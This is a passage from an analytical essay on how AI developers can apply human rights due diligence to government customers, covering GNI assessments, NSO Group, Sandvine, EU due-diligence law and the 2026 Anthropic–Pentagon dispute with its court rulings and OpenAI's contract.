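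Customers may also object that they never agreed to publicity. The developer can avoid this by including the reporting terms in its first offer. Some ministries will then choose a supplier that discloses less, and the developer will lose revenue. It may also lose some well-run customers whose own rules forbid any disclosure, so it should be willing to negotiate over timing and detail before it gives up a sale. If a ministry refuses even to be counted anonymously among 60 customers, the developer has reason to examine that ministry's plans more closely.

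Retaliation is a harder problem, because a developer can't remove the risk by careful drafting. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026, and in June the company suspended two powerful models to comply with a national security order, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026). Other developers can see from these events how much power the government has over their business, although neither was a response to a report on state customers. Governments can also threaten staff, who are among the people Principle 21 protects.

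A developer can lower the risk by reporting on every government in the same format and on the same date each year. A refusal listed as one of five is less of a public insult than a press release about a named ministry. But people in that country then don't learn that a supplier thought the ministry too dangerous to serve, and another developer may sell to it without knowing about the refusal. Where a named warning could prevent grave harm and the developer has no local staff to endanger, it should consider giving one despite the likely reaction.

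## Have these frameworks changed what companies do?

The clearest effect is on procedures. In 2004 Yahoo's headquarters had no process for reviewing the Beijing police's request. By 2021 every company that the Global Network Initiative (GNI) assessed had senior staff directing its human rights work, reported to its board on that work, and had a process for escalating difficult issues. It is much harder to tell how many people these procedures protected. Companies keep most of the relevant decisions secret, and nobody seems to have compared companies that adopted the procedures with similar companies that did not.

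### How a GNI assessment works

A member company of the Global Network Initiative (GNI) chooses its assessor from a list of firms the GNI has accredited, and negotiates the cost and timetable directly with that firm. The *GNI Assessment Toolkit* (2024) divides the work into two parts.

In the process review, the assessor goes through standard questions about the company's policies, staff and oversight. Many of the answers are short. For example, the toolkit suggests 50 words on how the board oversees the company's use of the GNI Principles.

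The second part usually has eight case studies. The toolkit suggests that four cover specific government demands and strongly suggests that at least two cover due diligence. Civil society groups, investors and academics in the GNI can propose cases. The company and the assessor make the final choice, but the assessor's report has to explain why they left out any case the other members recommended.

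The company may write the first draft of most of the report, including the case studies. The assessor then checks the draft against documents and interviews, and adds comments and recommendations. The company gets two chances to correct errors and remove confidential material. The assessor must say whether it saw enough information to do the assessment.

GNI members then question the assessor and the company. Finally, the board votes, without the company present, on whether the company is making good-faith efforts to implement the Principles "with improvement over time".

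A company can pass this assessment after serious mistakes. Suppose an email company answered 5,000 government demands in two years and wrongly exposed a dissident in 40 of them. If the assessor picked four demands at random, the chance of finding at least one of the 40 would be about 3 percent. The real chance is higher, because the other members propose cases they already find worrying. But the assessor would use a bad case to see whether the company's procedures work in practice, not to judge how the company handled it. This suits an organisation that wants companies to admit mistakes and learn from them, but a dissident can learn very little from a pass.

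### What the assessments found

The Global Network Initiative's fourth assessment cycle covered company policies and cases from October 2019 to October 2021. According to its report, *The GNI Principles at Work*, six assessors conducted 114 interviews and examined 88 cases at eleven companies: BT, Ericsson, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nokia, Orange, Telenor, Telia, Vodafone and Yahoo. Sixty-eight of the cases were in response to suggestions from members outside the companies.

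The GNI board found that all eleven companies were making good-faith efforts, as it had for every company in the three earlier cycles. The assessors reported that the companies had procedures for the main steps the GNI expects, from getting a government demand in writing to challenging it.

Telenor passed a Global Network Initiative (GNI) assessment for a period that included the eight months after Myanmar's coup, although Norway's OECD contact point later found its due diligence there inadequate. The GNI's board considered effort and improvement across the whole company, while the contact point considered whether Telenor's precautions in Myanmar matched the danger. An AI developer could therefore pass a GNI assessment despite handling its most dangerous customer badly.

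The Global Network Initiative began its fifth assessment cycle in July 2024. According to its *GNI Annual Report 2024*, 14 companies are going through the cycle in three groups until mid-2026. Members who don't sit on the board can now take part, and a randomly selected group of them makes the first decision on each company. Companies can also ask members for advice on a difficult case before the assessment, which might help a developer that has to answer a ministry soon.

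The Global Network Initiative now encourages equipment makers, which don't usually receive government demands, to submit cases about how they check customers, especially governments, before a sale. An AI developer could be assessed in the same way.

The results of the fifth cycle appear in instalments in annual reports. The first came with the 2025 report on 4 November 2026, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Insights from the 2025 GNI Public Assessment Report* (2026). The fourth cycle is still the latest with published results for a full group of companies.

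### Scores and unanswered letters

Ranking Digital Rights assesses technology companies without relying on the GNI. In 2025 it scored 14 large companies on what they disclose about governance, free expression and privacy. Most had improved since 2022, but none scored above 50 percent. American companies still disclosed more than the others about how they respond to government demands.

X, formerly Twitter, had the largest decline in the index's history. After Elon Musk bought the company, it cut its human rights team, published no transparency report in 2022 or 2023, and removed many of the reports it had published since 2011. A new owner can evidently quickly undo a decade of voluntary disclosure.

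The index is weaker evidence of whether companies protect people. Ranking Digital Rights found that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent regularly assess how government rules affect expression and privacy. All three still have to comply with Chinese censorship. Their assessments may reduce some harm, but a disclosure score doesn't measure whether they do.

The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre uses a simpler measure. When a news outlet or campaign group publicly accuses a company of abuse, the Centre invites the company to respond. The Centre's *Accusations and actions* covers more than 700 such invitations to over 300 technology companies from 2013 to 2023.

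| Group | Share of invitations answered |
|---|---|
| All technology companies | 48 percent |
| GNI members | 60 percent |
| Members of the UN Global Compact, a voluntary corporate pledge | 65 percent |
| Members of neither | 37 percent |
| Companies with a human rights policy | 62 percent |
| Companies with no human rights policy, code of conduct or transparency report | 36 percent |
| Allegations related to armed conflict | 43 percent |

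GNI members answered more often, but this doesn't show that joining made them more responsive. Companies that join may already have been more willing to talk, and a large company is more likely to employ someone to answer such letters. The GNI figure is also based on only 113 invitations. A company that replies with a flat denial counts the same as one that admits a problem and fixes it.

Companies' response rate to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre fell from 57 percent in 2018 to 40 percent in 2023, while the Centre was also contacting more companies. In 2025 the Centre and a partner asked eleven companies to respond to a report on harm to women and other groups. Only Foxconn and Samsung did, according to the Centre's *Tech companies respond to allegations of gender-based harm*. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, whose businesses all belong to the GNI, were among the nine that didn't.

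### What outsiders can't check

The Global Network Initiative's full assessment reports are confidential, and the published versions combine cases and leave out many of the names. According to the Initiative's *Assessment Reports* page, this preserves companies' ability to push back on excessive government demands.

That is a good reason to hide some details. If an interior ministry learned that a company's local lawyers always delay requests that lack a signature, it could correct the form. But it is a weaker reason to withhold totals, because the GNI could report how many of the demands it reviewed ended in full compliance, partial compliance or refusal without naming a country or company.

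The assessors also depend on what the company shows them, and companies can withhold material to protect legal advice, users' privacy, contracts or trade secrets. In the fourth cycle, when assessors weren't given a document, they sometimes interviewed the managers involved or read the file on an employee's screen. Every assessor said it had seen enough, but the company had chosen the assessor and could choose another next time, so an assessor that wants repeat business has some reason not to complain. The Global Network Initiative's *Assessment FAQ* lists protections against this, including a 12-month ban on an assessor taking a job with the company or doing other GNI-related work for it.

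If a company fails, the GNI can require corrective steps, place it under special review and finally expel it. The board did not fail any company in the first four cycles. Either the members were all making reasonable efforts or the standard is too easy to meet, and outsiders can't tell which because the full reports are confidential. Expulsion would end the GNI's access to the company. Because membership is voluntary, the GNI also has to consider that a harsh verdict might drive away the companies it most wants to influence.

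Secrecy led to the GNI's best-known resignation. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) left in October 2013, four months after Edward Snowden's first disclosures about surveillance by the US National Security Agency. EFF had worked with the companies in the GNI for years, but it now knew that American law prevented them from telling fellow members about some of the government's demands, and it no longer felt able to sign joint statements with them.

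EFF acknowledged that many people in the industry opposed the surveillance and that the GNI had asked the US government to allow more transparency. The GNI regretted EFF's departure and continued to campaign for greater transparency. In its first assessment of Google, Microsoft and Yahoo, published in January 2014, the GNI conceded that the assessors could not examine secret national security demands.

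Both sides had a point. The companies couldn't lawfully reveal the orders, and leaving the Global Network Initiative (GNI) did not make the orders public. But the members had been asked to vouch for a system whose most intrusive part they couldn't see. The GNI still lists US national security letters and foreign intelligence orders among the things companies may be unable to disclose. An AI developer with a classified contract would likewise be asking its assessor to vouch for work the assessor couldn't see.

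### NSO Group

NSO Group is the closest precedent for a company that sells a powerful digital product to governments and claims to choose them on human rights grounds. Its Pegasus spyware can read a phone's messages and switch on its microphone. In September 2019 NSO adopted a human rights policy that cited the Guiding Principles. The company promised to check customers before a sale, put human rights terms in contracts and investigate reports of misuse.

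In its first transparency report, published in June 2021, NSO said it had turned down more than $300 million in business because of its human rights reviews, and had disconnected five customers since 2016 after investigating misuse.

Less than three weeks after the first report, 17 news organisations published the Pegasus Project, an investigation based on a leaked list of 50,000 phone numbers that the reporters believed NSO's customers had selected as possible targets. Amnesty International examined 67 of the phones and found signs of Pegasus, or of attempts to install it, on 37. NSO denied that the list showed Pegasus targets, but Amnesty's finding did not depend on what the list was, because the evidence came from the phones themselves.

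Researchers also documented abuse that began after the policy took effect. In January 2022 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, and the digital rights group Access Now reported that Pegasus had infected the phones of 35 journalists and activists in El Salvador between July 2020 and November 2021. Many of them worked for *El Faro*, a news site that had reported on the government's dealings with gangs. The government denied being an NSO customer.

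Whether the procedure was bad or NSO failed to apply it seems to vary by customer. The terminations suggest that NSO sometimes applied it, though only after the harm. In the Saudi case, however, The New York Times reported in 2021 that NSO had cancelled its contract in 2018, after the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, and resumed the business the following year with the Israeli government's encouragement. If so, the company recognised the danger and acted on it, but commercial and political interests then prevailed. No questionnaire would have prevented NSO from resuming the business, but a rule that only the board could restore a suspended customer, and had to publish its reasons, might have made it harder.

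The El Salvador case is harder to classify. Whoever the customer was, it either passed NSO's review or never had one, and then used the spyware for more than a year against people whose work was easy to look up. NSO said it could not see whom its customers targeted, though it could demand their records when it investigated. It therefore depended on victims and researchers to report misuse, even though the spyware was sold mainly on its ability to go unnoticed by victims.

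Almost every sale of NSO's Pegasus goes to a police force or spy agency that wants to enter someone's phone secretly, so NSO would have few safe customers to approve even if it reviewed them honestly. A developer of general-purpose language models can refuse the riskiest agencies and still sell to thousands of hospitals and tax offices. It therefore has less reason than NSO to dismiss unfavorable findings, at least until military and police contracts become a large part of its revenue.

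### A vendor that left twenty countries

Sandvine, a company founded in Canada, makes equipment that inspects and manages internet traffic. Governments have used it to block websites. In February 2024 the US Commerce Department put the company on its trade blacklist for supplying the Egyptian government with technology for monitoring and censoring the web. The department removed Sandvine eight months later, after the company promised to leave non-democratic countries.

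AppLogic Networks, Sandvine's successor under new owners, took over in March 2025 and joined the Global Network Initiative (GNI) as an observer that November. The GNI's *GNI Welcomes New Observer Member* (2025) reports AppLogic's commitment to focus on democracies. According to AppLogic, Sandvine completed its exit from more than 20 non-democracies on 31 December 2025. AppLogic became a full GNI member in November 2026, according to the GNI's *News & Media Releases* page.

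AppLogic's exit changed who gets the product more than anything in the GNI's published assessments. But the trade blacklist came first, and AppLogic says it consulted the US government about the exit. The voluntary framework may help the company keep its promises, but it probably isn't why the company made them. "Democracies only" is also a crude rule, because it would exclude a harmless health ministry in a monarchy while allowing a sale to an elected government that spies on reporters.

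### What frontier developers have committed to

By late 2026, the older technology companies had made most of the formal commitments. The table covers companies that build large AI models. The last column counts published studies of how a company's technology affects rights, excluding studies of its suppliers.

| Company | Human rights policy | GNI member | Published human rights assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
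| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes, including Foley Hoag's study of sales to US police and immigration agencies |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes, a 2019 study of a tool for recognising celebrities' faces |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes, including a 2022 study of content moderation in Israel and Palestine |
| Amazon | Yes | No sign of membership | None apparent |
| OpenAI | No separate policy apparent | No sign of membership | None apparent |
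| Anthropic | No separate policy apparent | No sign of membership | None apparent |
| xAI | No separate policy apparent | No sign of membership | None apparent |

The Global Network Initiative lists Google, Meta and Microsoft for its current assessment cycle, but none of the other four. A company that had just joined would not be listed, because new members assess themselves first.

OpenAI and Anthropic have rules that protect people's rights, including their usage policies and their procedures for police requests. Anthropic also drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights when it wrote principles for training Claude. But unlike a human rights policy based on the Guiding Principles, a rule about how the model should behave doesn't commit the company to investigate a customer, consult the people at risk or help them obtain redress.

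The formal commitments are a poor guide to what happened in the two best-known disputes. Microsoft had made all three when journalists found Unit 8200's archive on its servers, while Anthropic had apparently made none when it refused two uses that the Pentagon wanted. Two cases can't show that the commitments are useless, and Microsoft's may have made it easier for staff and investors to demand an investigation. But the cases do suggest that a firm limit on particular uses can matter more than a general policy. Google's experience is consistent with this, since it had a human rights policy and GNI membership in February 2025, when it dropped its 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.

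### Who can enforce the standards?

Someone harmed by a state's use of a model can complain to an OECD national contact point, the kind of body that examined Telenor. About 50 governments have one. Since 2011, the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies have included a human rights chapter based on the Guiding Principles, and a 2023 revision made it clearer that due diligence covers the sale and use of technology.

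An earlier British case shows how hard it is to prove a complaint about a sale to a state. In 2013 Privacy International and other groups complained that Gamma International had supplied surveillance software that Bahrain used against activists. The British contact point found that Gamma's approach to human rights was inconsistent with the guidelines, and criticised the company's lack of a human rights policy. It could not confirm that Gamma had supplied Bahrain because the company would not say. The contact point had no power to make Gamma answer, pay compensation or stop selling.

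Most frontier developers are American, so many complaints about them would go to the US contact point. That office offers mediation but doesn't decide whether a company broke the guidelines. A developer could decline mediation without facing a finding against it.

Shareholders can ask for an investigation and sometimes get results without winning a vote, as they did with Foley Hoag's review of Microsoft. The votes are usually advisory. At Alphabet and Meta, the founders also have control through shares with extra voting rights, so other investors can embarrass management but can't outvote it.

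Courts and trade officials have more power. WhatsApp sued NSO for using its service to install Pegasus on about 1,400 phones, and in May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $167 million in punitive damages. The judge later cut this to about $4 million but ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp. The legal issue, however, was unauthorised access to WhatsApp's systems, not NSO's failure to screen its customers. A developer that supplied a model lawfully would not face the same claim.

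The European Union has gone furthest in turning due diligence into law. Its Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, adopted in 2024, requires large companies to identify and address harm to human rights and the environment. Legislators narrowed it considerably in amendments completed in February 2026. It now covers EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and worldwide turnover above €1.5 billion, and foreign companies with turnover above €1.5 billion inside the EU. These companies must comply from July 2029. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover, but the amendments removed the EU-wide rule on civil liability, so a victim's right to sue will depend on national law.

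The largest American developers could meet the turnover threshold by then. Mistral, the best-known European developer, probably has too few employees.

The directive has a larger gap for state customers. It covers a company's own operations, its subsidiaries and its "chain of activities". On the supply side, this chain includes the people who make a product or provide services for it. On the customer side, it includes only the distribution, transport and storage that partners carry out for the company, not what customers do with the product. It also excludes the distribution of export-controlled goods, including much surveillance equipment, once a government has authorised the export.

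Under this directive, the developer in the invented example would have to investigate abuse of the workers who label its training data. It would have no clear duty to investigate what the interior ministry did with the summaries, even if police used one to jail a journalist. The journalist's lawyer could argue that the directive covers the decision to sell because it was part of the developer's own operations. No court has ruled on that argument, and none is likely to before 2029.

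## What happens when the state refused is the developer's own government?

When a developer turns down a foreign interior ministry, the ministry can do little except buy from someone else. The developer's home government can do more, because it also regulates the developer and does business with many of its customers. Anthropic learned this in early 2026, when it refused to drop two limits on the Pentagon's use of its model Claude.

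### From contract to ultimatum

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. Their relationship with the company was good at first, according to the undisputed facts set out in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026). The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 Anthropic's policy for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon could choose a target and strike it without a human decision.

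In autumn 2025 the department wanted to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of its restrictions, but not those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department. He did not think Claude could conduct autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

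On 9 January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. The order made a term under negotiation with one company a requirement for every AI contractor.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, the department would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from other agencies and from the military's partners. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that these threats are inconsistent, because one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other as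 essential.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the department makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give it the access it wanted. The next afternoon President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the department and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The following day Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

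### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth relied on two laws with similar wording, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" it |
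| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Upheld by 2 votes to 1 (25 September 2026) |
| Why the department acted, according to the court | To punish Anthropic for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |

In San Francisco, Lin found that the government had backed away from its main argument, that Anthropic might have hidden access to models the military was using, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's remaining argument was that it distrusted the company, which Michael's four-page memo justified partly by Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that the department had retaliated against protected speech, had denied Anthropic a hearing it was owed, and had applied a law aimed at saboteurs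 too broadly. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), she also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to military contractors. But she stressed that the department could choose any AI supplier it liked.

The D.C. Circuit had already refused in April to suspend the other designation while the case continued. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing wartime procurement. Anthropic therefore remained excluded from the department's supply chain while Lin's orders protected the rest of its business.

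### The D.C. Circuit's decision

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. The argument depended on the meaning of "manipulate". CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, says in its commentary *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority took the word to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, for good reasons or bad. A company could therefore be a supply chain risk because of "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

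On this definition, Anthropic's ordinary work counted against it. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Katsas noted that the company admits training Claude not to perform certain tasks and that this training had stopped government users more than once. Anthropic answered that it had no "kill switch" and couldn't interfere with a model once the military had installed it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the opinion at length, reports the majority's reply that every new version comes with Anthropic's training and that the department cannot keep using models "trapped in amber".

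The majority also relied on a dispute over a military operation. According to media reports in the court record, Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a defence contractor, about the role of Anthropic's technology in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that this made the department doubt whether the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Lin treated it as undisputed that Amodei had told the department, before it acted, that the company had no objection.

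The 2018 law allows an exclusion only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Katsas accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" without examining every contractor's use of Claude. He rejected the free speech claim because, in his view, the department had acted over Anthropic's refusal of an essential contract term, not its support for regulating AI. He also found that the lack of advance notice had done no harm, since Anthropic later got a chance to respond and failed to change Hegseth's mind.

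Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the words around it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that Congress meant deliberate subversion by deception. Anthropic had told the department openly what it would not allow. Henderson warned that the company's likely replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

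The majority has a point about the text, since Congress wrote "adversary" in the older law and "any person" in the newer one, which suggests that it wanted the newer one to cover more people. But a law can cover more people without covering more kinds of conduct, and an openly negotiated contract term hardly seems like the kind of threat that belongs in a list beginning with sabotage. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary when the record of Congress's debates pointed to different threats.

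The evidence about motive is mixed too. Hegseth set a deadline for accepting the clause and threatened the designation if Anthropic missed it, which supports Katsas's view. Michael repeatedly complained in his memo about the company's public statements, and his email of 4 March doesn't read as if he thought he was writing to a saboteur, which supports Lin's. Which view is right matters less to a developer deciding whether to refuse its own government than it does in court, because either way the company refused a contract term and its government labelled it a security risk.

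Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The department has not waited for the case to end, and in September it expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

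### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, and revised it after a backlash. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy" and that OpenAI should not have rushed it, according to IHRB.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| "All lawful use" | Refused | Accepted, with prohibitions made explicit in the revised terms |
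| Mass domestic surveillance | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Autonomous weapons | Prohibited lethal autonomous warfare | Prohibited directing autonomous weapons |
| High-stakes automated decisions, such as social credit scoring | Not one of its two limits | Prohibited |
| Means of enforcing the limits | Contract only, with no view of how the military used the model | Contract, cloud hosting, OpenAI's safety systems and cleared staff, by its own account |
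| Outcome | Excluded from the supply chain | Became a supplier |

On paper, the Pentagon accepted more limits from OpenAI than Anthropic had defended. The public record doesn't explain why. OpenAI's wording may leave more to the government's interpretation of the law. The department had also just expelled one supplier and may not have wanted a fight with another. Or it may have objected to Anthropic's public campaign more than to the limits themselves, as Lin's ruling suggests. Amodei offered a less charitable explanation in a leaked internal memo, calling OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He was criticising a rival that had just taken his customer, which is a reason to give his opinion less weight. But IHRB also reports that OpenAI admitted it could not control how the government would use its technology, which is hard to reconcile with the company's description of its safeguards.

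OpenAI got its clearer terms after signing, when a supplier usually has less leverage. Relying on later changes would be risky, because the pressure on OpenAI came from a backlash that another developer might not face, or might not hear about if its contract were secret.

The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could also make OpenAI's safeguards a liability. A developer that hosts its own model can notice and stop abuse, as a human rights review would recommend. But if "manipulate" includes openly controlling what a product does, and "deny" includes declining to provide a function, then a supplier with more control looks like a bigger risk. Anthropic's best defence was that it had no control over installed models. The court did not consider OpenAI's arrangement, and a later court might distinguish it from Anthropic's, perhaps because the department agreed to OpenAI's controls.

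### How much due diligence was there?

Anthropic handled the request fairly well by the standards of the frameworks' procedures. Its chief executive discussed the terms in writing. The company gave up most of its limits and explained why it kept the others. It also offered to help with a transition, which reduced the harm that a sudden withdrawal could do. Telenor had failed to plan for that harm in Myanmar. Keeping a written record proved useful, because the emails later helped Lin conclude that the private talks had been respectful.

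The content of the limits is harder to reconcile with the Guiding Principles. Anthropic prohibited mass surveillance of Americans, but everyone has a right to privacy, and foreigners were the more likely targets of a military intelligence service. A company may have reasons to treat Americans and foreigners differently, because foreign intelligence is a normal function of a state and a government can turn domestic surveillance against its own voters and opponents. But in a rights review, the company would have had to make that argument openly and then consider what protection foreigners should have, which the two limits do not specify.

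IHRB also cites reports that the US military used Anthropic's technology in some form in the war with Iran. It urges the company to explain how, or to investigate and publish the results, as Microsoft did. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, the military says humans make the final decisions. But a model that ranks targets for a tired officer can still contribute to a wrongful strike, so the limit on autonomous weapons would not be enough to prevent this harm.

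IHRB praises Anthropic's stand but says the company has often framed its ethical commitments in terms of its leaders' values, above all Amodei's. The evidence supports this criticism. Amodei appealed to conscience, and Anthropic told the court that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values". A new chief executive could have different values, and people outside the company have no procedure for challenging the current ones. IHRB recommends a public human rights policy, based on the Guiding Principles and built into the company's governance.

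A human rights policy might also have helped Anthropic argue with Hegseth, who dismissed its limits as "ideological whims". He would have had slightly more trouble saying that about a standard that the UN Human Rights Council endorsed unanimously and that the company applied to every government. The policy probably would not have changed the result, because the department objected to any limit beyond the law. Anthropic's leaders held to their values under heavy pressure, while Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance despite having a human rights policy. Anthropic would do best to have both a policy and leaders who hold to their values.

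### What the Guiding Principles ask of the buyer

Principles 4 to 6 concern states that own, support or buy from companies. Ruggie reasoned that a state has more responsibility and more influence when it is part of the transaction.

Under Principle 4, a state should take extra steps against abuse by companies that it owns or controls, or that receive substantial support from its agencies, and should require human rights due diligence where appropriate. A developer doesn't join this group by signing an ordinary contract, but it would if the government bought a controlling stake in it. Ruggie added that when a company's acts are legally attributable to the state, an abuse by the company may violate the state's own obligations. If Hegseth had compelled Anthropic to supply Claude, he might have made it easier to hold the government responsible for the results. Anthropic would also have faced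 the conflict between national law and human rights that Principle 23 addresses.

Under Principle 5, a state that contracts with companies for services that may affect people's rights keeps its own obligations and should exercise adequate oversight. Ruggie was thinking of privatised services such as water and prisons, but an intelligence service that uses a commercial model to analyse private messages raises the same concern.

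Principle 6 treats contract terms as a way to promote respect for rights among suppliers. Hegseth's January directive used them for nearly the opposite purpose, telling officials to remove limits that a supplier might have added to protect people. The department could fairly reply that nothing in Principles 4 to 6 requires a government to accept a supplier's conditions, and that its own lawyers, inspectors and courts provide the oversight. Principle 5 leaves room for that answer, provided the oversight works. Punishing a company because it tried to limit harm is much harder to reconcile with Principle 6. Even if the limits were clumsy, the normal response would have been to buy elsewhere, and other suppliers will have noticed the punishment.

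No international court enforces these principles against the United States. A congressional committee or government auditor could still use them to ask, for example, which official assesses the effects on rights before a purchase, and whether the "any lawful use" clause has removed safeguards that nobody replaced.

### When the customer can punish the supplier

Ruggie expected that a company might have too little leverage over a customer, but he did not plan for a customer with far more leverage over the company.

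The agreement with Anthropic was worth at most $100 million a year. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least 20 times the agreement's annual value. Most of that risk came from Hegseth's order to contractors. If a developer earns 2 percent of its revenue from its own defence ministry and another 30 percent from companies that also supply the ministry, it loses 2 percent when the contract ends, but an order like Hegseth's puts 32 percent at risk. A board that would give up the contract on principle may not be willing to risk nearly a third of the company's revenue.

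The threat does damage before a court can stop it. Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March, 27 days after the announcements. By then more than a hundred corporate customers had contacted Anthropic with doubts, and one partner had switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. A smaller developer might have given in during the first week. Lin's later ruling again reduced the consequences of refusing, at least for now, by confining the penalty mostly to military business.

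The government can also use export controls, which were the basis for the June 2026 order that made Anthropic withdraw two models until 1 July. Officials were worried about cyberattacks and asked OpenAI to limit a release that same month, so the order was not necessarily retaliation. But such a power can affect a negotiation even if the government never misuses it, because a developer in a dispute with one department knows that another can take its best product off the market within days, and that it might struggle to prove why.

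Anthropic had some leverage too. Hegseth ordered the company to keep serving the department for up to six months, which suggests that the military could not replace Claude immediately. In April senior White House officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun using it. A developer with something the government badly wants may find allies in other agencies, but only while its models are better than its competitors'.

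A developer can prepare for this kind of pressure by limiting how much of its revenue depends on one government and its contractors, and by setting aside money for a legal fight. It can also avoid unnecessary provocation. Lin's account suggests that publicity made a private settlement harder, though Anthropic had every right to argue in public and voters had good reason to want to hear the argument.

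### Who should decide how an army uses AI?

The department's first argument is that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. People who dislike surveillance may welcome Amodei's judgement, but chief executives they trust less would have the same power. One could refuse to let the military use a model to defend an ally he disliked, and another could forbid a use that a court had expressly approved. Because only a few companies can build the best models, their preferences could shape foreign policy without voters being able to change them.

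Soldiers also need equipment they can depend on. Suppose an air defence crew uses an AI system to sort radar tracks, and 60 missiles arrive in four minutes. There may be no time for a human to approve each shot, and there is certainly no time to call the AI's developer. Michael told the court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call in real time to get an exception to a limit. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought a role in operations beyond the two prohibitions. But an army has to plan for bad cases, and Katsas called the prospect of AI models shutting down in the middle of an operation "deeply sobering". Contractors also build Claude into their own products, so a commander may not know which systems carry a supplier's restrictions.

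Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the most moderate version of this case. He filed a brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit, yet he agrees that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier selling the military something it can't do without while keeping control over its lawful uses.

The department said it wanted neither of the disputed uses. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, called mass surveillance of Americans illegal and said the military did not want AI for weapons that operate without human involvement. The argument was therefore mostly about authority. According to the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, the department's view was that it, not a private company, must decide which functions are safe. A buyer can coherently hold that position even with no current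 plan for the disputed uses, because plans change in a war.

Anthropic's defenders can answer that refusing to sell is not a veto. The department remained free to use any other model for either purpose, and Hegseth said he had many other suppliers. The democratic argument justifies ending the contract and may justify keeping Claude out of military systems, but it does not justify requiring a company that makes aircraft parts to stop using Claude to write its payroll software. This reply would be weaker if one developer were so far ahead that the military had no real alternative.

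Suppliers also know things that elected officials don't. An aircraft maker that has tested the wings doesn't usurp civilian control by warning an air force not to fly above a certain speed. Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was a similar technical warning. His objection to surveillance was less technical, since it concerned what the law ought to forbid, which a legislature has the better claim to decide. But legislatures can be slow, and the officials who would run the surveillance don't have the same claim.

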